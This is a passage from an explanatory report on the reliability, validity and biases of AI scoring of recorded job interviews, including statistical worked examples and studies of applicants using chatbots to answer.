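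HireVue's .72 and the .44 for separate interviews both compare two different performances by the applicant, so the higher figure suggests that AI scoring is more consistent than scoring by two different interviewers. Part of the advantage comes from using the same model both times. If the speech-recognition software makes errors because of an applicant's accent in both interviews, those errors lower both scores and count as part of the stable true score. Two human interviewers are less likely to make the same errors.

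### Different raters and the Spearman–Brown formula

Human ratings of recorded answers vary a good deal too, and HireVue's models learn from those ratings. Liff and colleagues report a reliability of .66 for the average rating of an answer, with 2.28 raters per answer on average. An average is more reliable than a single rating because the raters' errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If one rating has reliability ρ and the raters' errors are unrelated, averaging k ratings leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is then

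R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

To find the reliability of one rater, we can solve this for ρ:

ρ = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = .66 / (2.28 − 1.28 × .66) = .46

A single rater's scores have a reliability of .46, so more than half of the variation in them is error. The figure is .48 if we use the 2.1 ratings per answer that the paper's totals imply. Starting from .46, averaging two raters gives a reliability of .63, three give .72 and five give .81. An employer that asks one recruiter to watch each recording therefore gets less reliable scores than one that averages several recruiters' ratings.

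Liff and colleagues describe their .66 as slightly higher than the single-rater figure from an earlier study of written essays, but .66 is the reliability of an average of several ratings. Hickman and colleagues report a single-rater reliability of .61 for the essay raters, well above .46.

Other raters of recorded interviews have had similar difficulties. In Hickman and colleagues' samples, single-rater reliability for personality was .46 among three doctoral students and .27 among four undergraduates. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which presents a new set of AVIs rated by trained observers, reports lower reliability for job competencies than for personality traits. Personality ratings were more reliable when the question targeted the trait, which supports writing a question for each quality an employer wants to measure.

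Experienced assessors can be much more reliable. Those in Schleicher and colleagues' study were familiar with the job and had two days of training, and the formula gives a reliability of .71 to .82 for a single assessor. They also had an hour of conversation to judge, whereas a typical recorded answer lasts less than two minutes.

### When two scores are clearly different

Reliability describes a whole group of applicants, but a recruiter usually wants to know how far to trust one score. The standard error of measurement answers this by giving the typical size of the error in a score:

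standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of .72, the standard error of measurement is √(1 − .72), or .53 standard deviations. The 95% range around a score therefore extends about one standard deviation on either side.

Comparing two applicants is harder because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is √(.28 + .28), or .75 standard deviations, so two applicants must differ by about 1.47 standard deviations (1.96 × .75) before the gap is clear at the 95% level. If scores are normally distributed, only about 30% of randomly chosen pairs differ by that much.

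HireVue's adaptability score, for example, has a reliability of .74 and, in the training data, a standard deviation of 0.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. At those values, two applicants' scores must differ by about 0.54 points before we can be 95% confident that the gap isn't just measurement error. An applicant who scored 3.4 and one who scored 3.1 could easily swap places if they both recorded the interview again.

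For an employer with one vacancy, the higher scorer is still the better choice. If two applicants' scores are half a standard deviation apart, the higher scorer also has the higher true score about 71% of the time. With a gap of a full standard deviation, this rises to 87%.

If an employer instead sets a minimum score that half of applicants reach, an applicant who passes once has a 76% chance of passing again, by the formula used earlier for interview scores and job performance. About one in four of those who pass would have failed on another day. An applicant whose true score is half a standard deviation above the minimum still has a 17% chance of failing.

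These calculations apply to one competency at a time. Employers often average scores on several competencies, and the average should be more reliable than the individual scores. Asking more questions about the same competency also helps. By the Spearman–Brown formula, adding a second question would raise the reliability of a typical competency score based on one question from .68 to .81.

The real gain from asking more questions is probably smaller than predicted. Five questions should raise a reliability of .68 to about .92, but communication, which HireVue scores on about five answers, only reaches .82. Communication may simply be harder to score consistently than other competencies. Some sources of error, such as a bad night's sleep or a poor microphone, probably also affect the whole interview, and extra questions on the same day cannot average them out. The employer would have to let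 applicants record a second interview on another day.

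## Agreement with human raters and the traits the scores measure

Convergent validity is the correlation of a score with another measure of the same quality, which for AI scores is usually human ratings of the same answers. Discriminant validity is evidence that scores for different qualities are distinct. If applicants' scores for dependability and problem solving almost always match, the second score gives the employer almost no new information.

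Employers need both kinds of evidence, because a model trained on ratings also reproduces the raters' mistakes.

### Agreement on competencies

Liff and colleagues compared their models' scores with trained raters' scores for the same answers from real applicants. The average correlation was .66, ranging from .55 for team orientation to .74 for compassion. Eleven of the fifteen competencies had correlations between .65 and .70.

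Errors by the raters hold these figures down. Even a perfect model could not match ratings that are partly random. To estimate how well the model would match error-free ratings, we can treat each rating as the sum of a stable part, which is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and a random error. If the errors have nothing to do with the AI score, they widen the spread of the ratings but leave their covariance with the AI score unchanged. With r for the observed correlation and R for the reliability of the ratings, the correlation between the AI score and the stable part is

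r / √R = .66 / √.66 = .81

The software's scores correlate .81 with the raters' shared opinion, so they account for about two-thirds (.81² = .66) of the variation in that opinion. One rater's scores correlate .68 (√.46) with the shared opinion, and the average of 2.28 raters, the number HireVue used per answer, correlates .81. The software therefore follows the shared opinion about as closely as the average of two or three raters does, and more closely than one rater alone.

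The correction removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If all the raters like confident speakers, that preference counts as part of their stable opinion, and a model that learns it gets credit for accuracy. This is a risk here because all thirty raters had the same training and used the same scales. The corrected correlation also depends on the estimate of reliability, R. It would be .76 if R were .75 and .89 if R were .55. The uncorrected .66 is itself too high if the language model was fine-tuned on some of the test answers, as it may have been.

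Also correcting for the AI score's test-retest reliability of .72 would wrongly raise the figure to .96. Most of the change in scores between two interviews comes from applicants giving different answers, and here the software and the raters judged the same answer.

The correction is more useful for comparing competencies.

| Competency | Correlation with raters | Reliability of the ratings | Corrected correlation |
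|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | .74 | .66 | .91 |
| Safety and compliance | .70 | .70 | .84 |
| Communication | .66 | .63 | .83 |
| Problem solving | .65 | .67 | .79 |
| Willingness to learn | .58 | .67 | .71 |
| Team orientation | .55 | .70 | .66 |

Raters agreed with one another at least as closely on team orientation as on any other competency, so rater error cannot explain why the software did worst on that competency. The amount of training data does not explain it either, since team orientation and compassion both had about 1,900 answers. Perhaps good and bad answers about teamwork use much the same words, while answers that show compassion use distinctive ones.

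Even a corrected correlation of .81 doesn't show what the raters were judging. Suppose two-thirds of the variation in their shared opinion about dependability came from storytelling and one-third from actual dependability, and the two were unrelated. A model that measured storytelling perfectly and dependability not at all would correlate .82 (√⅔) with the shared opinion. Multiplying by .81 to allow for rater error gives a correlation of .66 with the actual ratings, the same as HireVue's average. Nothing suggests that the raters were this far off, but the correlation can't rule it out.

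### Separate competencies or one general skill

To see whether the scores are distinct, Liff and colleagues examined 48,252 interviews at 34 employers in which the software had scored several competencies. Scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average. Communication correlated .74 with the others on average, and its highest correlation was .83, with composure. Without communication, the average is about .56 if every pair of competencies counts equally.

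Scores for the same competency in two separate interviews correlate only .68, so scores for different competencies could hardly correlate much higher than that even if they measured the same thing. Dividing their actual correlation of .56 by .68 gives .82, a rough estimate of the correlation between the stable parts of two different competency scores. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because a poor microphone or a bad day affects all the answers in one interview, but it may also be too low, because applicants who remember their earlier answers push the .68 up.

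This means an applicant who scores above the median on one competency has a 69% chance of scoring above the median on another, and a 74% chance of doing so again on the same competency in a repeat interview. Scoring applicants on composure instead of problem solving therefore changes their ranking much less than a recruiter might expect from the names.

Liff and colleagues see some evidence that the competencies are distinct. For thirteen of the fifteen, the AI score correlated significantly more with raters' scores for the same competency than with AI scores for other competencies. The difference was not significant for negotiation, and for communication the correlation with other AI scores was higher. But these correlations are not directly comparable. The software and the raters judged the same answer, whereas scores for different competencies usually came from different answers, and an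 applicant can have a good example for one question and a poor one for the next. The two sets of correlations also came from different groups of applicants.

A fairer test is the multitrait-multimethod design, in which people and software both score the same applicants on several qualities. The software's dependability score should agree better with human ratings of dependability than with human ratings of problem solving. HireVue's training data don't allow this test, because raters scored each answer on only one competency plus communication, and no interview supplied answers for more than one competency. Liff and colleagues recommend such a study.

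The overlap probably has several causes. Raters scored communication at the same time as the main competency, and applicants who explain things badly give them little evidence of anything else. The software also used one language model, fine-tuned on communication ratings, for every competency. Some of the competencies are probably related, since conscientious people, for example, should do well on dependability, drive for results and safety.

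Human raters also struggle to keep competencies apart. For *AVI-Personality*, five recruiters rated 646 people on integrity, collegiality, social versatility and development orientation, and on their overall suitability for a management traineeship. All five ratings fell on a single dimension in a principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in a set of measures. The four competency ratings together explained 87% of the variation in the overall rating. The recruiters had watched all six of a person's answers before rating anything, so a good general impression could raise every rating. The people they rated were also volunteers in a mock interview.

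Liff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an even worse result, in which each person had two live structured interviews designed to measure the same three qualities. Ratings of the same quality in the two interviews agreed less than ratings of different qualities did.

On this evidence, HireVue's competency scores mostly reflect a general ability to answer interview questions well, with a smaller part specific to each competency. A single overall score may still be useful if that general ability matters for the job. There is much weaker evidence for using the separate scores to profile an applicant's strengths and weaknesses.

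### Personality in mock interviews

Personality research offers a stricter test of what software can measure, because researchers can compare the software's scores with participants' descriptions of themselves as well as with raters' impressions. But most of the participants were students or paid volunteers, who were not competing for a job.

Hickman and colleagues trained their models on mock interviews with 1,073 people, made up of 324 online workers and two groups of students (432 and 317). Each group answered different questions. The online workers answered very open prompts, such as describing a dream job, while one student group answered one question written for each of the Big Five personality traits. Trained students watched the recordings and rated everyone on those traits. Most participants also rated their own personality in a questionnaire.

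The researchers built separate models to predict the raters' judgements and the questionnaire results, using words, voice and facial movements. They tested each model on the other two groups, who had answered different questions. Scores from the models trained on raters' judgements correlated .40 on average with the ratings of people held back from training in the same group, and .37 with the ratings in the other groups. This small drop is encouraging for employers that write their own questions, although the drop was larger for agreeableness.

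The models trained on questionnaires correlated only about .1 with people's self-descriptions in their own group and .07 in the others. (Liff and colleagues describe the models of raters' judgements as twice as accurate, but the gap is much wider than that.)

The results also varied by trait. The table shows averages over the three groups, with each model tested on people from the group it was trained on.

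| Trait | AI score and raters | Raters and self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .65 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .09 |
| Openness | .35 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .30 |
| Emotional stability | .27 | .20 |

Extraversion is easy to see in a recording. In all three groups, the models gave higher extraversion scores to people who said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied their smile more. Conscientiousness is harder to judge from a few minutes of talk, and the raters' impressions of it were almost unrelated to how people described themselves. The software's scores still agreed with the raters' at .42, largely because both seem to have been based on the same features of speech. The conscientiousness models gave higher scores to people who said more and used more long words, and lower scores to those who often said words like "OK" and "yes".

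People flatter themselves and sometimes misjudge themselves in self-descriptions, so Hickman and colleagues also checked the scores against the students' grades and admission test results. Conscientious people tend to get better grades in college, so a good conscientiousness score should predict them. The AI scores had correlations between -.05 and .11 with college grades, none of them statistically significant. Their correlations were between .10 and .19 with SAT verbal scores and between .09 and .21 with high school grades. The conscientiousness score may therefore reflect a student's vocabulary as much as whether they finish their work on time.

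Discriminant validity was better than in many human interviews, but still limited. When the models scored a new group, their scores for a trait correlated .37 with the raters' scores for that trait and about .20 with the raters' scores for other traits. The models' own scores for different traits correlated about .30 with each other. In an earlier study of human-rated personality interviews that Hickman and colleagues use for comparison, the corresponding figures were .32, .20 and .57. The models' scores distinguished traits better than those interviewers' ratings did, but their scores for different traits still correlated almost as strongly with each other (.30) as their scores for a trait did with the raters' scores for it (.37).

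### Questions that target a trait

In *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), 710 people answered eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness in a mock AVI. Models that used words, voice and face explained 32% of the variation in observers' ratings of the two traits and 12% of the variation in self-descriptions. Treated as squared correlations, these percentages correspond to correlations of about .57 and .35. The models explained more of the variation in a trait when the question was relevant to it, so asking relevant questions seems to help.

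The same models explained 44% of the variation in ratings of overall interview performance, a correlation of about .66. They predicted interview performance better than either personality trait. Similarly, HireVue's scores seemed to reflect mainly the general quality of the answers.

| Compared with the AI score | Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters' competency ratings | Liff and colleagues | Real applicants | .66 |
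| Ratings of interview performance | *Beyond traditional interviews* | Mock interviews | about .66 |
| Observers' ratings of two traits | *Beyond traditional interviews* | Mock interviews | about .57 |
| Trained raters' ratings of five traits, new questions | Hickman and colleagues | Mock interviews | .37 |
| Self-descriptions of two traits | *Beyond traditional interviews* | Mock interviews | about .35 |
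| Self-descriptions of five traits, new questions | Hickman and colleagues | Mock interviews | .07 |

*AVI-Personality* suggests why targeted questions work. Its 646 participants, American adults with an average of 16 years of work experience, applied for a fictitious management traineeship. They answered two general questions and four aimed at traits from the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. Twelve raters with nine hours of training scored their personalities. On the targeted questions, the correlation between raters' scores and participants' self-descriptions was .42 for extraversion and .41 for conscientiousness, but only .25 for agreeableness and .22 for honesty-humility.

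The .41 for conscientiousness is far above the .09 in Hickman and colleagues' mock interviews, probably in part because of the question. Participants had to think of times when their work or workspace was disorganised and say how typical that was of them, which is close to answering a questionnaire item aloud. Volunteers may well admit to being disorganised, but applicants who want the job have a good reason not to, so agreement might be lower in real hiring.

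People watching the same recording also agree with each other more easily than they agree with an outside measure. In the same data, the raters' personality scores explained 18% to 27% of the variation in the recruiters' ratings, depending on the competency, while self-descriptions explained 3% to 11%. The personality raters and the recruiters were different people, but they saw the same performances, so a charming speaker could impress both groups.

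### The AVI Challenge

Researchers often compare scoring systems by running them on the same public data. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* points out that many earlier contests relied on social media clips, in which nobody was answering an interview question. The AVI Challenge, the competition that Hung and colleagues entered, uses mock interviews instead. Its 2026 edition had 644 participants, who answered the same six questions as the participants in *AVI-Personality* and appear to be nearly all the same people. The organisers gave entrants data for 450 people to train their systems and 64 to check them, and kept back the results for the other 130 to judge the entries.

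The 2025 contest used ratings on behaviourally anchored scales. The 2026 contest asked entrants to predict self-descriptions, which is harder because a recording may show little of how people see themselves. The organisers judge the entries by mean squared error. Hung and colleagues' cross-validated mean squared error of 0.34 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.59 points on the five-point personality scale.

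A squared error is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how much people differ on the trait. If nearly everyone describes themselves as honest, a system that predicts the average for every person will have a small error but be useless for ranking them. This may be why Hung and colleagues' error was about twice as large for extraversion (0.38) as for honesty-humility (0.19), although extraversion was the easiest trait to judge in Hickman and colleagues' data. A contest's results would be more useful to employers if they also included correlations.

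Most of the predictive accuracy in this collection also comes from text. *AVI-Personality* compares systems that use text, sound, images or all three to predict the trained raters' personality scores. Systems that combined all three did best, but only modestly better than strong text-only systems.

### Cognitive ability

Cognitive ability strongly predicts job performance, so an interview that measured it accurately could save employers a separate test. Reasoning tests also give researchers a more objective standard than raters' opinions, because they have right and wrong answers.

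Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, built models to predict general mental ability, verbal ability and intellect as strangers perceive it from a recording. They tested the models in two samples of mock interviews. Interviewees' words predicted all three best, and adding voice and facial movements did not improve the predictions. The researchers recommend using only words to assess cognitive ability.

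They found that scores from the model trained on observers' ratings of intellect were more strongly related to other measures of ability, and to outcomes, than the ratings themselves were. This can happen because each observer makes random errors, while a model trained on many ratings learns mainly what the observers have in common. Similarly, scores from HireVue's model agree more closely with the raters' shared opinion than a single rater's scores do. A model's scores can therefore be more accurate than the ratings it was trained on, provided that the raters' errors are mostly random and their shared opinion is mostly right.

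However, the three models picked up similar behaviour, and the intellect model showed limited discriminant validity. People with a large vocabulary who speak fluently probably get high scores on all three. Such scores are useful for jobs that depend on speaking or writing well, but they would put an engineer who reasons very well but explains things poorly at a disadvantage. A written reasoning test would give that engineer a better chance.

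Developers can train models directly on test results instead of observers' ratings. *Better job application systems* (2025) recommends such validated labels, together with behaviour that applicants would find hard to fake, and presents a prototype that assesses general mental ability from AVIs. This removes the raters' shared biases from the training data, but a model can still learn shortcuts, as Hung and colleagues suspected when background details predicted ability at least as well as the interviews did.

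### Large language models as scorers

Zhang, Koutsoumpis and Oostrom (2024) reported the first careful tests of general language models on AVIs in *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, to score personality and interview performance from simulated interviews. Without any training on rated answers, the models matched or beat models built for the task on some measures. However, their accuracy was uneven and their reliability was low. The researchers also found signs of bias and advised caution in high-stakes decisions.

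Work in 2026 has concentrated on giving language models examples of human judgement, as Wang and colleagues did with the hotel interviews. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the examples from a separate set of interviews, with different questions from the ones being scored. This matters for employers, who rarely have thousands of rated answers to their own questions but could use someone else's.

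Their system first describes each recording in text, including the person's voice and visible behaviour. It rewrites the rated interviews to fit the new questions, then finds the rated people whose behaviour is most similar to the new person's. From these it picks a few with very different personality ratings, so the examples cover both high and low scorers. Three language models independently score the new person using the examples and their human ratings, and the system averages the three scores.

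Shan and colleagues tested this in both directions between two collections of mock interviews. The mean squared error was 43.8% lower than with the best method that used no examples for four traits in one collection (644 people), and 17.0% lower for two traits in the other (677 people).

How much this would help an employer depends on which part of the error shrank. For any two sets of scores, with averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, the mean squared error is

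(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

Only the last term depends on whether the software ranks people in the same order as the raters. Language models tend to rate people too favourably, which inflates the first term. Suppose human ratings average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a model's scores average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate .50 with the ratings. The error is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.40, or 0.85. If giving the model a few examples lowers every score by 0.6 points, the error falls by 42%, to 0.49, but the correlation and the applicants' ranks do not change.

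This change would help an employer that rejects everyone below a minimum score, but not one that ranks applicants. Shan and colleagues' examples may well have improved the ranking too. In their tests, having the language models read the rated interviews worked better than copying the personality scores of similar people, so the models were drawing something useful from the new person's behaviour. A correlation would show how much they drew from it.

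Outside hiring, GPT-5.4's ratings of research interviews agreed with human ratings about as closely as HireVue's scores agree with its raters, but the tasks and scales are too different for a direct comparison.

An employer can check a current model on its own questions fairly cheaply by having trained people rate a sample of past answers and correlating their ratings with the model's scores. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the correlation precisely. If the correlation is .66 with 50 answers from different applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .47 to .79. With 200 answers, it narrows to between .57 and .73.

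## Influences on the score that are unrelated to the job

Two equally dependable applicants can get different dependability scores because one of them talks more, owns a better microphone or reads out an answer from a chatbot. Psychologists call such differences construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from anything other than the quality, or construct, that the score should measure.

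Some irrelevant influences, like a barking dog, are temporary, but others, like a habit of giving long answers, stay with the applicant and can make the score look more reliable. Whether an influence is irrelevant also depends on the job. Fluent speech is part of the work in a call centre but has little to do with repairing lifts.

### Long, fluent and confident answers

Hickman and colleagues' models of extraversion and conscientiousness gave higher scores to people who said more, probably because the human raters had done the same. HireVue's published model has no variable for answer length, but a longer answer usually contains more different words and so triggers more of the model's word indicators. Part of the effect of length may be legitimate, because people with more experience have more to tell. Time limits restrict the effect, and Orji (2025), in *How asynchronous video interview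 design features influence interviewees' experience*, notes that such design choices influence interviewees' behavior and performance.

Language models may also give lower scores to answers that sound unsure. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers wrote a confident and a hedged answer to each question and had a language model rate both from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. An employer could run a similar test with its own scoring prompt by adding "I think" and "maybe" to a few dozen past answers. If the scores drop, they depend partly on how the applicant speaks.

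### Preparation time and retakes

Brenner studied how preparation time affects human ratings, using 51 people who were not applying for a job, and warns that it can inflate the ratings. This doesn't change a ranking if everyone gains equally from the extra time. However, University of Calgary (2023) notes that AVIs differ in whether they limit answers and allow applicants to re-record them. An employer that changes these settings during a hiring round can no longer compare earlier applicants with later ones.

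Retakes probably favour applicants with free time and a quiet room. In *Opportunities and challenges of asynchronous video interviews*, a study of human resources professionals in Türkiye, one participant said that candidates who communicated very well in recordings lacked the same energy face to face. Another said that revised answers did not reflect candidates' real communication skills. These are recruiters' impressions, and the researchers did not measure the difference.

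Practising with software may help applicants less than they hope. *Asynchronous Video Interviews and Artificial Intelligence* (Skousen, Steffen and colleagues, 2022) tested AI feedback on a large AVI service and found no evidence that it improved interviewees' performance.

### Exaggeration and invented experience

Researchers disagree about whether AI scoring makes applicants embellish their answers more. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025) studied 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers in recorded AVIs or live video calls, with or without AI assessment. Interviewees reported or showed less deception in AVIs than in live calls. AI assessment also reduced the most serious kind, extensive image creation, which includes inventing experience. Human interviewers had trouble spotting deception in either format, but were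 somewhat better at spotting extensive faking in AVIs.

*From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, found the opposite effect of AI. In their most realistic experiment, 398 people recorded an AVI for a two-hour writing job that paid $50, and the researchers hired 100 of them. People who knew only that AI would evaluate them admitted to making up more than those who expected a human evaluator, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Most people admitted to very little (the average was 1.51). The difference almost disappeared when the researchers explained what the software would look at and why.

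This is the stronger evidence, because the groups were about three times as large and the result also appeared in an earlier experiment with 466 people. The explanation may account for part of the disagreement, since applicants who understand how the software works have less reason to guess what it scores highly. Suen also co-authored the second study.

In the experiment with 466 people, a commercial platform scored "affinity", meaning traits such as politeness and cooperation, from facial expressions. The group that fabricated the most had the highest average score, 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for those who expected a human evaluator. Human raters who watched the recordings without seeing the AI scores gave this group lower ratings. When raters could see the AI scores, they relied on them and discounted their own judgement.

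The platform told the researchers that its predictions correlated above .95 with the traits, compared with .27 to .65 in Hickman and colleagues' study. We can learn little from the result about software that scores only the transcript, but such software also can't check whether a story is true.

Applicants may also change how they describe themselves without lying. Research summarised by HR Dive has found that people who believe AI is assessing them emphasise their analytical skills and play down their intuition and emotions. An applicant for a caring job could therefore hide the qualities the employer wants.

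### Background, lighting and equipment

An applicant's home could reveal their religion, family or income to a human rater. In *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews*, Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2026) looked for bias from such cues in 626 online participants' mock interviews, which hiring managers rated, and in real interviews with 523 applicants to competitive education programmes. They coded clothing, room tidiness, the background and technical problems.

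Backgrounds that revealed personal or protected characteristics were very rare and had no relationship with the ratings. Recording problems were also rare and only modestly related to the ratings. Giving raters a standard scoring method reduced rating differences between the sexes but not the other biases studied. The study covers only human ratings, so it cannot show how software would score the same recordings.

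In February 2021, reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested a product from the Munich company Retorio that scored personality from video. An actress gave the same answer several times, and her scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. The scores also changed when the reporters edited a bookshelf into the background or altered the brightness.

In July 2021, *MIT Technology Review* tested MyInterview and Curious Thing. The reporter Hilke Schellmann answered English questions by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article. MyInterview's software transcribed the German as nonsensical English and still rated her a 73% match for the job. Curious Thing, which interviewed applicants by phone, scored her English 6 out of 9.

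These tests involved very few people, so they show that such errors can happen but not how common they are. Retorio has since moved into coaching software for sales teams and Curious Thing into phone agents for customer calls, while MyInterview went on selling video interviews. A bookshelf cannot affect a model that uses only the transcript, but a poor microphone or an accent that the speech-recognition software handles badly still can, by causing transcription errors.

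### Answers from a chatbot

Applicants can easily use AI in an AVI because they can see the question, often have time to prepare and have nobody watching. Some ask a chatbot for an answer and read it out. Others use apps made for live calls, which can listen to the question and suggest a reply without any typing, as HR Daily Advisor reports. Built In describes demonstrations in which applicants read the answers from a phone, a second monitor or a see-through window on top of the video call.

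In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,675 people who took a hiring test in the third quarter of 2024. Fewer than 3% reported using generative AI, and up to 19% reported using it in combination with other tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher in a second survey of 3,356 applicants a year later. Both surveys covered tests rather than AVIs, and applicants have a reason to hide AI use, so the real share in AVIs could be much larger.

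In an Institute of Student Employers survey described in Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, including unauthorised AI use. This figure includes every employer that had seen or suspected at least one case, so a large employer could be counted because of a single applicant among thousands.

#### How far AI help raises scores

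The most direct experiment is in *ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?* (Canagasuriam and Lukacik, 2025), which randomly divided 245 online participants into three groups. One group answered an asynchronous video interview unaided, another read out ChatGPT's answers word for word, and the third gave ChatGPT their résumés and adapted what it wrote. Human raters gave both ChatGPT groups considerably higher ratings than the unaided group for content and overall performance. They rated delivery no differently and thought the ChatGPT groups were less honest. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the gain in content is probably larger now.

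Applicants' scores in real hiring have changed little since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at least on tests. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, compared large samples of applicants from before and after the release and found practically no change in scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test. Callen, in *Gen AI & Interviews*, writes that PeopleScout, the recruitment company where she heads assessment design, had also seen little disruption in its own data. PeopleScout runs such assessments for employers, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

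These results are compatible with large gains for applicants who use AI. If 3% of applicants each gained a full standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. AI is also better suited to helping with an AVI than with a personality test, because the applicant has to answer a set question in several sentences, which chatbots do well.

#### Detection by raters and software

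Interviewers can sometimes tell when candidates use AI to answer questions. HR Daily Advisor describes an experiment by the assessment company PDRI in which interviewers in live video interviews could detect people who relied entirely on AI, because their answers were vague and repeated the same buzzwords. AI did better on technical questions than on questions about past behaviour. *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* reports an earlier test of coding interviews in which ChatGPT's answers fooled interviewers.

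Raters of AVIs have less evidence than live interviewers. The recruiter whom Tech Times UK interviewed looks for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but an applicant who prepares before recording can answer without delay. Raters also can't ask follow-up questions. A model that scores only the transcript has no information about eye movements or a flat reading voice.

HireVue's chief data scientist told Entrepreneur in 2024 that there was no reliable way to detect generative AI. Even a fairly good detector would flag many applicants who had not used AI. If 10% of applicants use AI, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else, then out of 1,000 applicants it would flag 80 who used AI and 90 who did not. In the Greenhouse poll that Human Resources Director covered, 90% of employers believed they had rejected real candidates because an application looked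 fake or AI-generated, and 57% of recruiters had added another human interview.

Telling applicants the rules is easier than catching those who break them. In Robie and colleagues' 2024 study, all three warnings tested reduced reported use of AI, and a warning about the consequences did so again in 2025. Some of the reduction may come from applicants who still used AI but were less willing to admit it. The warning also has to say what the employer forbids. Hirevue's *Do Cheaters Prosper* (2025) notes that each company defines cheating differently, and some of its customers regard ChatGPT as a normal tool for programmers.

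#### Why equal gains preserve the ranking

Help from chatbots makes interview scores less valid only if it changes how applicants rank. Suppose that a score is the sum of the applicant's ability and a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between score and ability is then 1/√2, or .71. The table shows what happens to this correlation when chatbots add points in different ways.

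| Gain from AI help | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|
| Nobody gains | .71 |
| Everyone gains 2 points | .71 |
| A random half of applicants gain 2 points | .58 |
| Weaker applicants gain more, by half a point for each point of ability | .45 |
| Stronger applicants gain more, by half a point for each point of ability | .83 |

If everyone gains 2 points, the ranking and the gaps between applicants stay the same, but 92% of applicants would now pass a minimum score that only half passed before.

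If only a random half of applicants gain, their extra points act as a second random error. The gain is either 0 or 2, so its variance is 1, and the correlation between score and ability falls to 1/√3, or about 0.58. If weaker applicants gain more, the help closes part of the real gap in ability while the random error stays the same, so the correlation becomes 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45. If stronger applicants gain more, the gap widens and the correlation rises to 1.5/√3.25, or about 0.83.

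In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and colleagues develop and test a more general version of this argument. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged their expertise. ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. On average, weaker candidates gained slightly more than stronger ones, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more than non-experts and the evaluators became more accurate. These were human judgements of written text, so the size of the effect on AI scores of recorded answers could be quite different.

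#### Why the same help can give unequal gains

Words unrelated to the job can also affect an AI score, because its weights come from old answers. The small adaptability model used earlier to explain ridge regression had a weight of 1.00 for "adjusted", 0.50 for "learned" and −0.25 for "husband". In its eight unaided training answers, "husband" caused about 5% of the variation in scores.

Now suppose that every new applicant asks the same chatbot for help, and it puts "adjusted" and "learned" into every answer. The two words then contribute 1.5 points to every score, so they no longer distinguish applicants. All the remaining variation comes from "husband", which has nothing to do with adaptability. Applicants who would have used both words anyway gain nothing from the help, while those who would have used neither gain 1.5 points.

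If a chatbot added the same words to every applicant's answers, and no applicant would have used any of them unaided, every score would change by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. Real chatbots' additions are only partly the same, because applicants give them different résumés and stories to work with. Developers could retrain the scoring model on newer answers, but good phrases that nearly everyone uses will no longer help to predict the ratings.

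Researchers disagree about how much applicants' use of generative AI affects the prediction of job performance. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI help with coaching for a test and argue that it can help or harm both applicants and employers. Mirowska, in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long-Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, replies that employers who do not think carefully about which qualities they are assessing could predict performance less accurately and damage later working relationships. Skill in using a chatbot is relevant to a job that involves writing with one every day, but an AVI is a poor test of that skill because the employer sees only the finished answer, not how the applicant produced it.

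## Validity: whether the scores predict job performance

Criterion-related validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that matters to the employer, usually job performance. The outcome, called the criterion, can be a supervisor's rating, a sales figure, customers' opinions of the service or an accident record.

AI scores for recorded interviews seem to predict job performance, though not strongly. Nearly all the published evidence comes from five samples in a study by Liff and colleagues, most of whom work for HireVue.

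### Predictive and concurrent studies

In a predictive study, applicants record the interview before the employer hires anyone, and researchers compare the scores with job performance months later. In a concurrent study, people who already do the job record the interview, and researchers compare the scores with their current performance.

Concurrent studies are quicker because researchers don't have to wait for new hires to settle in. But current employees have less reason than applicants to prepare, exaggerate or get help from a chatbot. They also know the job, so a high score may be partly a result of good performance. For example, a call-centre agent who handles angry customers well will have good stories about them.

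A predictive study is closer to real hiring, but its correlation covers only the applicants the employer hired, because rejected applicants have no job performance to measure.

### Five American employers

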